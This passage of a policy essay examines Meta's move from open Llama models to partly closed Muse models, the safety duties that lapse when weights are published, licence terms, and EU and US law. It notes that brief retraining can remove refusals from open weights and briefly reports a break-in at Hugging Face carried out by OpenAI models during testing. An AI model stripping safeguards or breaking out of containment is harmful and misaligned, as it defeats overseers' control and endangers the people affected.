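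In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, valuing the company at about $29 billion. Scale supplies AI developers with training data, much of which people write or label by hand. Kahn reported that Meta's shares in Scale carry no votes, so the deal did not give Meta control of the company. It did bring Alexandr Wang to Meta as its first chief AI officer. Wang and Zuckerberg then recruited researchers from rival companies with pay packages that reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars, including shares.

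In a public letter at the end of July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that he wanted to build "personal superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people that would help each user pursue their own goals. He contrasted this with a central system that would automate most valuable work. He still wanted to share the benefits widely, but he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. The letter extended the 2025 framework's caution about dangerous models to the superintelligence Meta was now trying to build, so readers could no longer assume that Meta's best model would be open. Lambert recalls that the letter drew a lot of criticism.

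In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from its older AI research group and its AI product and infrastructure teams, but spared the new recruits building its largest models. The following month its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, announced that he was leaving. In March 2026 Meta created another unit, for applied AI, whose head reports to the chief technology officer rather than to Wang. According to Kahn, many people saw this as a hedge by Zuckerberg in case Wang's longer-term research took too long. Weiss (2026) reported in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* that the changes disoriented staff and that some found the new unit's data-collection work mind-numbing.

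LeCun had been Meta's best-known advocate of open models, and the older research group had published its work freely and produced the first Llama. Their decline left fewer people to object when the first Muse model came out closed, though it doesn't prove that the new leadership opposed openness.

### Closed, then open, then both

When Muse Spark launched on 8 April 2026 without downloadable weights, VentureBeat asked Meta whether it had stopped developing Llama. A spokesperson replied only that the current Llama models would stay available. Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include new open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Many developers had built products on Llama and saw the closed release as a loss. The software engineer Addy Osmani thought Meta's decision was understandable, given the competitive,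 safety and regulatory pressures on the company, but hoped it would reconsider.

Four months later it partly did. On 10 August Meta released the small Muse Glimmer and promised to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its strongest model, within a few weeks, as Ars Technica reported. The open version took 66 days to arrive, and by then Meta had launched two better models, Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September and Muse Wonder on 12 October.

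The extra safety training Meta gave Muse Spark Open may explain the delay. The delay also meant that Meta had better models to sell before it gave Muse Spark Open away. Meta sells access to Muse Wonder and reserves the larger Muse Wonder Full for subscribers to its coding product, Muse Code. It designed both for long tasks in which a model has to remember what a user told it earlier and keep trying when one approach fails.

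Meta could also have opened Muse Spark 1.3, but in September it had not decided whether to do so, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). Wang described 1.3 as better than any Chinese model then available. If he was right, its weights would have been the strongest anyone could download, and Meta could not have argued that attackers already had something as good. Meta could make that argument for Muse Spark Open, which trails several Chinese models. But Muse Spark Open and 1.3 share a base model, so a skilled group might recover some of what 1.3 can do by training the open version further.

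Wang confirmed the policy on the day of the October release, saying that Meta generally keeps its most advanced models closed for security and performance reasons. TechCentral.ie contrasted this with Zuckerberg's recent suggestion on a podcast that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret.

The pattern appears to have held through late November 2026. Muse Wonder stayed closed, and Meta launched its next model, Muse Ember, through its interface. Ember is small and cheap, so Meta evidently does not open everything below its best model. It decides case by case, and so far it has opened two Muse models and kept a larger number closed.

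### What openness brought Meta

Llama found users. Meta claimed 1.2 billion downloads by April 2025, along with tens of thousands of modified versions published by others. The download count overstates the number of users because it includes repeat and automatic downloads, but even a small fraction of it would be a large audience.

Outsiders also built tools. In March 2023, soon after the first Llama leaked, the programmer Georgi Gerganov wrote llama.cpp, a program that lets people run such models on ordinary computers. It became one of the standard ways to run open models, including those from Meta's Chinese rivals. This is good for users and gives Meta the cheaper software Zuckerberg hoped for in 2024. But because llama.cpp works equally well for everyone's models, it cannot help Meta gain ground on other developers of open models.

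It is harder to tell whether openness attracted researchers. Many scientists like to publish, so a company that lets them should find it easier to hire. But Meta paid far more than its rivals in 2025, which suggests that this advantage was not large. Some of the premium may have been needed to persuade people to join a company that had just failed publicly.

By April 2025, Meta had the downloads, the tools and two years of feedback, but Llama 4 still disappointed. Zuckerberg later called Muse Wonder "our first frontier model" in Meta's third-quarter results. Meta had presented Llama 3.1 405B as frontier-level in 2024, so either the company has raised its standard for "frontier" or it now thinks the open models never quite reached that level.

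Meta broadly lost ground while it was most open and gained some after it closed its best models, the opposite of what we would expect if openness had driven its progress. But this is only one company's history, and Meta changed its staff, methods and budget at the same time, so the sequence can't show that openness held it back. Llama 4 might have been worse without outside help. Other companies' records don't settle the matter either. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reached the front without opening their best models, while Zhipu and Moonshot AI publish theirs and have stayed fairly close behind.

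Rivals' openness probably helped Meta catch up, since its researchers reportedly used rivals' open models in training. They could have done this even if Meta had never released Llama.

### New methods, then more money

Artificial Analysis tested the first Muse Spark on the edition of its general index in use in April 2026. Muse Spark scored 52, according to *Life After Llama*, against 57 for both GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and 53 for Claude Opus 4.6. On the same index Llama 4 Maverick scored only 18 and Scout 13, as The Decoder reported. (Maverick's higher scores from 2025 come from an earlier edition and can't be compared with these.)

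The jump from Maverick's 18 to Muse Spark's 52 overstates what Meta achieved in a year. Maverick was a year old by then, so its low score reflected the whole field's progress as well as how far Meta had fallen behind. Muse Spark was also Meta's first reasoning model, a type that works through a problem in steps before answering, while the Llama models answered at once. Other developers had been selling reasoning models for more than a year, so part of the gain came from Meta adopting an existing technique late. Still, Muse Spark was five points behind the leaders, a stronger position than that of Maverick, which developers had largely dismissed.

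In *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta says it spent nine months rebuilding its pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. It changed the model's design, the way training adjusts the parameters, and the selection of data. Meta says the new training recipe achieves the same capabilities as Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing.

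To measure this, Meta trained a series of small models with the new recipe and fitted a scaling law, a curve that relates the computing used in training to a model's performance. It then compared how much computing the old and new recipes need to reach the same performance. By this estimate, the new recipe could produce a model as good as Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing the old one needed.

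Other companies improve their methods too, so not all of that gain counts as catching up. If the field as a whole became three times more efficient each year (a made-up figure), Meta would have needed a threefold gain in the year after Llama 4 just to keep pace. The rest of a tenfold gain, a factor of about 3.3, would have closed some of the gap.

The claim deserves caution because Meta measured the gain itself, extrapolated it from small models, and did not publish enough detail for anyone to repeat the measurement. The gain also looks larger because the baseline is Maverick, whose poor recipe was easy to beat. But Muse Spark's independent scores make a large improvement believable. Meta also describes the model as small and fast by design, which a company relying on size alone would be unlikely to choose.

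The other explanation is money. Meta's capital spending on data centres, servers and other long-lived equipment rose from $39.2 billion in 2024 to $72.2 billion in 2025. Meta (2026) expects to spend between $135 billion and $145 billion in 2026, up to 3.7 times the 2024 figure.

Counting doublings gives a rough comparison of the two explanations. A tenfold gain in efficiency is equivalent to about 3.3 doublings of computing power, while capital spending rose by about 0.9 of a doubling between 2024 and 2025. By this measure, better methods contributed more to Muse Spark than higher spending did. The measure is crude because the spending also covers the computers that choose posts and advertisements, and because a data centre begun in 2025 may not train anything until 2026. Meta's money also paid for the researchers who devised the methods, so the two explanations aren't independent.

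Spending seems to have mattered more for Muse Wonder. Meta trained it at Prometheus, a data centre that draws about a gigawatt of power, and built it on larger base models than Muse Spark's. To show the effect of the extra size, Meta compared Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder Full on tasks that it had concentrated on in later training and on tasks that it had not. It also varied how long each model could think. Both models improved on the unfamiliar tasks as they thought for longer, but Muse Wonder Full did better on them than would be expected of a Muse Spark model with the same score on the familiar tasks. Meta attributes the difference to the stronger base model.

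Benchmark scores can fail to show that kind of ability, and after Llama 4 Meta has good reason to demonstrate it. But Meta chose both sets of tasks and compared only its own models. Lambert, an outside observer, places the Wonder models roughly level with the best from OpenAI and Google on traditional benchmarks.

Advertising pays for most of this spending, but no longer all of it. In the third quarter of 2026, Meta's operations brought in $32.79 billion in cash and it spent $34.91 billion on capital, leaving free cash flow at minus $2.12 billion. In *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, Gerut (2026) reported that capital spending had nearly doubled in a year. Operating income fell 37%, mainly because of a $9.89 billion legal charge over social media and teenagers' mental health. Without the charge, it would have risen about 11%. Few developers trailing in 2025 had a business that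 could absorb such costs, so Meta's recovery is not much of a guide for other companies deciding whether to open their models.

### Why Meta returned to open weights

Even if openness did little to help Meta catch up, one reason to return to it was that Meta's American rivals offered few open models. Lambert counts more than 20 Chinese open models that would have been better than the best Western one without two October releases, Muse Spark Open and Beam, the latter from the American company Reflection. In August, Neil Shah of the research firm Counterpoint, quoted by 鲍 in *Meta开源最强AI模型，扎克伯格向OpenAI和Anthropic发起挑战*, said that developers want models they can download and that most of Meta's American competitors don't supply them. He added that small models running on people's own devices would save Meta the cost of cloud computing.

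The announcement may also have been aimed at investors. Meta's share price had fallen by about 10% that year amid doubts about its spending, and a prominent release was a way to show progress. The shares rose by as much as 2.6% on the day. Reassuring investors is a weak reason for a permanent policy, but it may have affected the timing.

The licence for Muse Spark Open suggests that Meta hopes to earn something from it. Products that use the model must display the words "Built with Muse", and companies above a certain revenue need a separate agreement. Lambert gives that threshold as $20 million a month, while the Financial Express reported $20 million a year. Other open developers use similar clauses to claim a share of what hosting companies charge. Lambert expects many people to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only the worst offenders. He thinks such terms are an unnecessary risk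 for a company trying to win developers back.

European law may also have motivated Meta. Constantin (2026), in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*, observes that the EU's exemption for open-source models rewards this split because it does not cover the most powerful models. But Meta's custom licence may be too restrictive to qualify, and the exemption cannot explain why Meta closed Muse Spark in April, since a closed model does not benefit from it.

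### Three readings of the 2026 closure

On the most favourable reading, Meta kept Muse Spark's weights closed for safety. It had rated the model "high" for chemical and biological risk before safeguards, and its new framework requires much stronger protections for weights that anyone can retrain. In its launch announcement, Meta judged the model safe "given its deployment context", meaning as a service that Meta hosted. It credited the model's refusals partly to filtering the pretraining data and partly to guardrails around the model, and only the filtering would have carried over to an open release.

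That account suggests the framework worked as intended when Meta kept the weights private, but the technical announcement gives no reason for the decision, and six months later Meta opened a more capable version of the same model. The additional safety training or the better Chinese models released in the meantime might justify the change, but Meta has not said which of them led to it.

The timing is a bigger problem for this reading. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Meta's next model might be closed. If that model became Muse Spark, as seems likely, Meta was already leaning towards a closed release four months before launch, probably before it had the final test results. Meta could have anticipated danger before measuring it, but Bloomberg also reported that Zuckerberg was concentrating on models that could make money.

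Commercial motives explain more of what followed. Meta gave selected partners early access to the interface, then opened it to outside developers in July with what Zuckerberg called "aggressive pricing", according to Weiss. *Meta Sparks A Price War* reported Zuckerberg's complaint that other companies' pricing "is very extreme and has very high margins". Meta can use its advertising income to undercut companies that depend on fees and subscriptions. Free Llama models once put pressure on those companies' prices, and a cheap closed model can do the same while also keeping its users as Meta's customers.

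At launch, though, Meta announced no price for the interface and let people use Muse Spark free in its apps. That looks less like an attempt to earn quick revenue from selling access than like Meta's usual business of attracting people with a free service and showing them advertisements.

A less flattering explanation is that the model was weak, and that after Llama 4 Meta could not risk another open release that developers would publicly criticize. Muse Spark was weakest at what developers care about most. It scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's coding index, ten points below GPT-5.4. On a test of professional work tasks, it was rated 1,427 against GPT-5.4's 1,676. If those ratings follow the usual chess scale, GPT-5.4 would win about four comparisons out of five. Meta trained version 1.2 for coding and then announced that it would release that version openly, which fits this explanation well.

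But Meta also gave Artificial Analysis early access to Muse Spark, which a company hiding from scrutiny would be unlikely to do. Meta had never before kept a model closed because it was behind, and Muse Spark Open trailed several Chinese rivals when it was released. Weakness may explain why Meta waited until its model could code, but not why Muse Wonder, a much stronger model, is closed.

Commercial interest therefore seems the most likely main reason for the closure. It fits the early reports, the price campaign and the decision to sell Muse Ember rather than give it away. Safety may still affect which models Meta opens, since a model can be both too valuable to give away and too dangerous to release. Better evidence could show how much each reason mattered.

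| Evidence | If safety decided | If commerce decided | If weakness decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Meta chose to close Muse Spark | After worrying risk tests | When it planned to sell access | After poor coding results |
| Muse Wonder's risk rating as a hypothetical open release | "High" | Could be "moderate or lower" | Could be either |
| Meta's choice about a low-risk model that sells well | Open | Closed | Open if it compares well |
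| Meta's choice after a rival opens a model as strong as Muse Wonder | More willing to open Muse Wonder | Closed while it earns money | Open if it still compares well |

Only Meta's internal records could settle the first row. The last two depend on future releases, and Ember would be evidence for the commercial explanation in the third if Meta's tests show that it poses little risk. Meta could provide the evidence for the second row in the full safety report it has promised on Muse Wonder. Its testers could retrain the model as an outsider would, rate the retrained model's risk, and publish that rating beside the one for the closed version. A "high" rating would support Wang's claim that security is one of his reasons. If the rating were "moderate or lower", Meta would need another reason for selling its best model instead of sharing it.

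## Which safety duties remain when the weights are public

A model can be more dangerous with public weights than behind an interface because the developer can no longer carry out some of its safety duties. Hosting companies and users can take over some of these duties, but nobody can take over the rest. We can't fairly accuse Meta of neglecting duties it can no longer perform, but Meta is still responsible for deciding to release the weights and give up that ability.

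| Duty | How a closed developer can neglect it | How an open developer can neglect it | Who carries it after download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Launch first and let customers find the faults | Test only the unmodified model | Anyone who modifies the model, for their own version |
| Safeguards in the weights | Rely on filters instead | Add refusals that brief retraining removes | Users, who can keep, strengthen or remove them |
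| System-level safeguards | Set filters too loosely | Leave hosts without advice or tools | Hosts, and people who run private copies |
| Monitoring of use | Ignore signs of abuse | Ignore abuse on the copies it hosts itself | Hosts; nobody for private copies |
| Security of the weights | Let a thief copy them | Let a thief copy models it has not published | Nobody, because there is no secret left to keep |
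| Correction and withdrawal | Leave a known flaw in place | Publish no corrected version or warning | Hosts and users can update; nobody can withdraw every copy |
| Incident reporting | Hide incidents it has seen | Give hosts and users no way to report incidents | Hosts, users and victims, who see what happened |
| Outside scrutiny | Refuse testers access | Withhold the results they need for comparison | Outside researchers, using the developer's published results |

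### Duties that lapse or move

Meta's duty to keep a model's weights secret ends when it releases them. It must still protect its unpublished models, including the version of Muse Spark 1.1 that it built without refusal training, since a thief would not even need to remove the refusals. Meta also takes on a new duty to help people check that a download is genuine, because anyone can republish an altered copy under the original name. Publishing a digital fingerprint of the files is an easy way to do this.

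Meta also loses the power to withdraw a model once its weights are public, but it keeps some power to correct the model, since many users will switch to a corrected version. Meta therefore has good reason to publish corrections quickly and to press hosts to adopt them.

Responsibility for filters and monitoring passes mainly to the companies that host the model. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* describes how outside companies' computers become part of an open model's distribution system. The developer gains reach without buying more computers, but other companies decide how closely to watch customers. Meta's model card, as quoted by Lambert, recommends that people deploy Muse Spark Open "with additional guardrails suited to the specific use case", but a host can ignore this recommendation.

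Someone planning misuse needs only one careless host. Suppose seven companies host a model, and each independently has an 80% chance of monitoring it properly. The chance that all seven do is 0.8⁷, or about 21%. A developer can raise that chance by supplying tools as well as advice. OpenAI, for example, has published two open-weight models, called gpt-oss-safeguard, that sort content according to a policy the user writes. A small host could use one as a filter instead of building its own.

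Outside scrutiny is the one duty that open release makes easier, since researchers can retrain the model and examine its internal calculations without permission. But they still need accurate claims to check. Williams (2026) recalls in *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break* that Meta reported Llama 4 results from specially tuned models and released different ones.

### Why testing before release carries more weight

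A closed developer can partly make up for poor testing by watching what happens after launch, but an open developer has much less chance to do so. In the earlier exposure example, a test that catches the flaw before release was therefore 13.5 times as valuable for the open developer as for the closed one.

The open developer also has to test more, including what retrained copies could do and uses it never intended. For example, OpenAI recommended its gpt-oss-safeguard models for sorting content rather than chatting with users, but it tested them as chatbots anyway because anyone could use them that way (*gpt-oss-safeguard technical report*, 2025). A closed developer could have declined to offer a chat service.

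Meta needn't repeat every test for every release. When OpenAI released a later model, it reused its worst-case estimates for the original gpt-oss models because it had added no biological or cybersecurity data. Similarly, one thorough attempt to retrain a Muse model for biology might cover several releases that share its base, provided that later training added nothing relevant. Hacking tests would be harder to reuse, since Meta trains these models to write code and each improvement in coding could also make them better at attacks.

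Publishing the results late is also worse for an open release, as with Muse Spark Open. The report on the closed Muse Spark is dated 28 April, but outsiders probably waited only about a week for it. Williams wrote on 20 April that Meta had released the report the previous week.

### Whether closed developers do any better

This comparison may be too favourable to closed developers, because it assumes that they perform the duties they keep. The Batch's *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier, Muse Spark 1.1 Undercuts Competitors* disputes the claim, which it attributes to a few leading labs, that open models are the danger and well-guarded proprietary models are the defence. The break-in at Hugging Face supports that scepticism, since OpenAI's closed models carried it out.

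But the break-in happened while OpenAI was testing its models, so it is evidence of poor containment during testing, a problem that open and closed developers share. We can learn little from it about how well OpenAI monitors its customers.

The objection is still partly right, because monitoring protects nobody if the company neglects it. Publishing the weights gives up a lot of protection if a closed developer's monitoring stops half of serious misuse, but very little if it stops 5%. Outsiders can rarely measure this share, so critics of open release shouldn't assume that it is high.

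Even a negligent closed developer can still start monitoring accounts, either on its own after a scandal or because a regulator orders it to, but nobody can monitor the private copies of an open model. Weak security also doesn't make a closed model equivalent to an open one, since a thief may keep the stolen files private.

### What the Muse licence can control

After release, the licence is Meta's main control over copies it doesn't host. *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) reports that the Muse Model License, which covers Muse Spark Open, bars military and critical infrastructure uses. Developers pay no fee to adapt the model or build it into their own software.

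Meta's older Llama 3.2 licence made the acceptable use policy part of the contract, so anyone who broke the policy also broke the contract. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) says that anyone who accesses or uses the model agrees to the policy. Lambert reports that the Muse licence also requires users to accept an acceptable use policy.

To enforce a contract like this, Meta must learn of the breach, identify the person responsible and find a court whose orders that person will obey. In the ChatBIT case, the researchers published their names, and Meta still had few ways to act against them. Most people who misuse the models will be harder to find. The rules are more useful against companies with lawyers and assets. These include large hosts, which can cite the rules when they remove a customer.

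Rules that mainly bind law-abiding users can also hinder defenders. A water company's lawyers might tell it not to use Muse Spark Open, even to look for flaws in its own software, while an attacker would ignore the licence. If Meta interprets its ban on use in critical infrastructure that broadly, the ban undermines Zuckerberg's argument that open models help defenders. A ban on letting the model operate pumps or power stations would make more sense, since a mistake there could hurt people.

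Products must display a "Built with Muse" label, and the record of similar rules gives a rough idea of how strictly people follow such terms. Lambert says Meta required a similar label for Llama, Moonshot AI tried the same with its Kimi models, and almost nobody complies. A missing label is easy to spot on a company's website, so if Meta tolerates missing labels, it seems unlikely to catch many people who hide what they are doing, although it may care far more about weapons than about labels. Lambert also calls the new licence "unproven in court".

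Sources disagree on whether the licence's $20 million revenue limit is monthly or yearly. Lambert gives it as monthly, which would come to $240 million a year. Financial Express and Riley give it as yearly, and Financial Express includes the revenue of affiliated companies. Riley applies the limit to companies that sell the model as a hosted service, while Lambert applies it to companies that deploy the model, not only those that sell access.

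The yearly limit on hosts is probably right, because Willison (2026) quotes a very similar clause from the licence for Moonshot's Kimi K3, which counts revenue "over any consecutive 12 months". The monthly figure may come from Moonshot's older licence for Kimi K2. InfoQ (2025) reports that this licence required products to display the model's name if they earned more than $20 million a month or had over 100 million monthly users.

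A host earning $50 million a year would need a separate agreement under the yearly limit but not under the monthly one. The difference matters for safety because Meta could use the agreement to require filters, monitoring and prompt reports of serious incidents. None of these accounts mentions such conditions, and Meta may mainly want a share of hosts' revenue. But it now has this opportunity with far more companies than it did under Llama's limit of 700 million monthly users.

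Muse Glimmer's Apache 2.0 licence bans no particular uses and gives Meta no influence over how people use the model. Meta may think a small model needs no such ban, or that a ban would do too little to justify deterring developers.

### Europe

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, usually the company that developed it. An ordinary provider must document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption for open-source models in Article 53 removes only the two documentation duties and does not excuse a developer from any safety testing.

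The Act reserves its main safety duties for models that pose systemic risk, and TechCentral.ie notes that these duties apply whatever the licence. Providers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure in Meta's April framework. Muse Spark Open would reach the Act's threshold after training on about 40 trillion tokens. Meta said it used more than 30 trillion for Llama 4, so the newer model may well have reached it.

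Even if it doesn't, its licence probably rules out the exemption. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines say that a licence is not open source for this purpose if it requires separate commercial terms for particular uses, as Meta's does for large hosts. Glimmer's licence should qualify.

As a rough test, the guidelines also treat somebody who modifies a model as a provider, with duties of their own, if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that trained the original. Weakening safeguards takes far less. Training Muse Spark Open on 300 million tokens, the amount O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their filtered models, would take about 8 × 10¹⁹ operations. If the original took 10²⁵, the limit would be more than 40,000 times that amount. Somebody could therefore remove the model's refusals and republish it without taking on a provider's duties, although other laws would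 still apply to what they did with it.

In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice, which explains how developers can comply with the AI Act. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. The code is voluntary, but Meta still has to obey the Act and show its compliance in some other way. The refusal is weak evidence of cutting corners on safety, since a company could object to the code and still test its models well.

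Under the code, companies need to secure a model's weights only until they publish them. They don't need to secure the weights at all if people can already download a more capable model. This exemption follows the marginal-risk argument, since stealing the weaker model would add little risk.

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to TechCentral.ie. Meta's revenue was $64.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate for a full year, the maximum fine would be about $7.8 billion, which is large enough to influence a decision before release. The Commission can also order a provider to withdraw or recall a model. For an open model, such an order could stop new downloads from official sites without removing the copies people already had.

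### The United States

In August 2026 the American government reportedly decided not to put open-weight models through its voluntary tests. Officials can still test an open model once it is public, as anyone can, but they lose the chance to persuade the developer to fix a serious problem before release. Leaving these models out therefore makes little sense for safety. For Meta, the outside auditor promised under the White House accord could fill some of the gap if it sees models before their weights are released.

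State law makes some of these duties legally binding. California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, covers models whose training takes more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest rules apply to large developers, defined as those with over $500 million in yearly revenue. It has no exemption for open weights, and its definition of deployment includes letting others modify or copy a model. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time it releases a new model, it must also publish a report that summarises its assessment of catastrophic risks.

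That deadline is especially useful for open models, but it might not have changed what Meta did in October. The model card may have contained enough to count as the required report. The law also may not have applied, because Muse Spark Open may not have reached the law's computing threshold, which is the same as the one in Meta's April framework.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A developer that releases its weights may never hear of an incident involving a private copy. The law also lets members of the public, such as a host or a victim, report incidents directly to the state, but it does not require them to.
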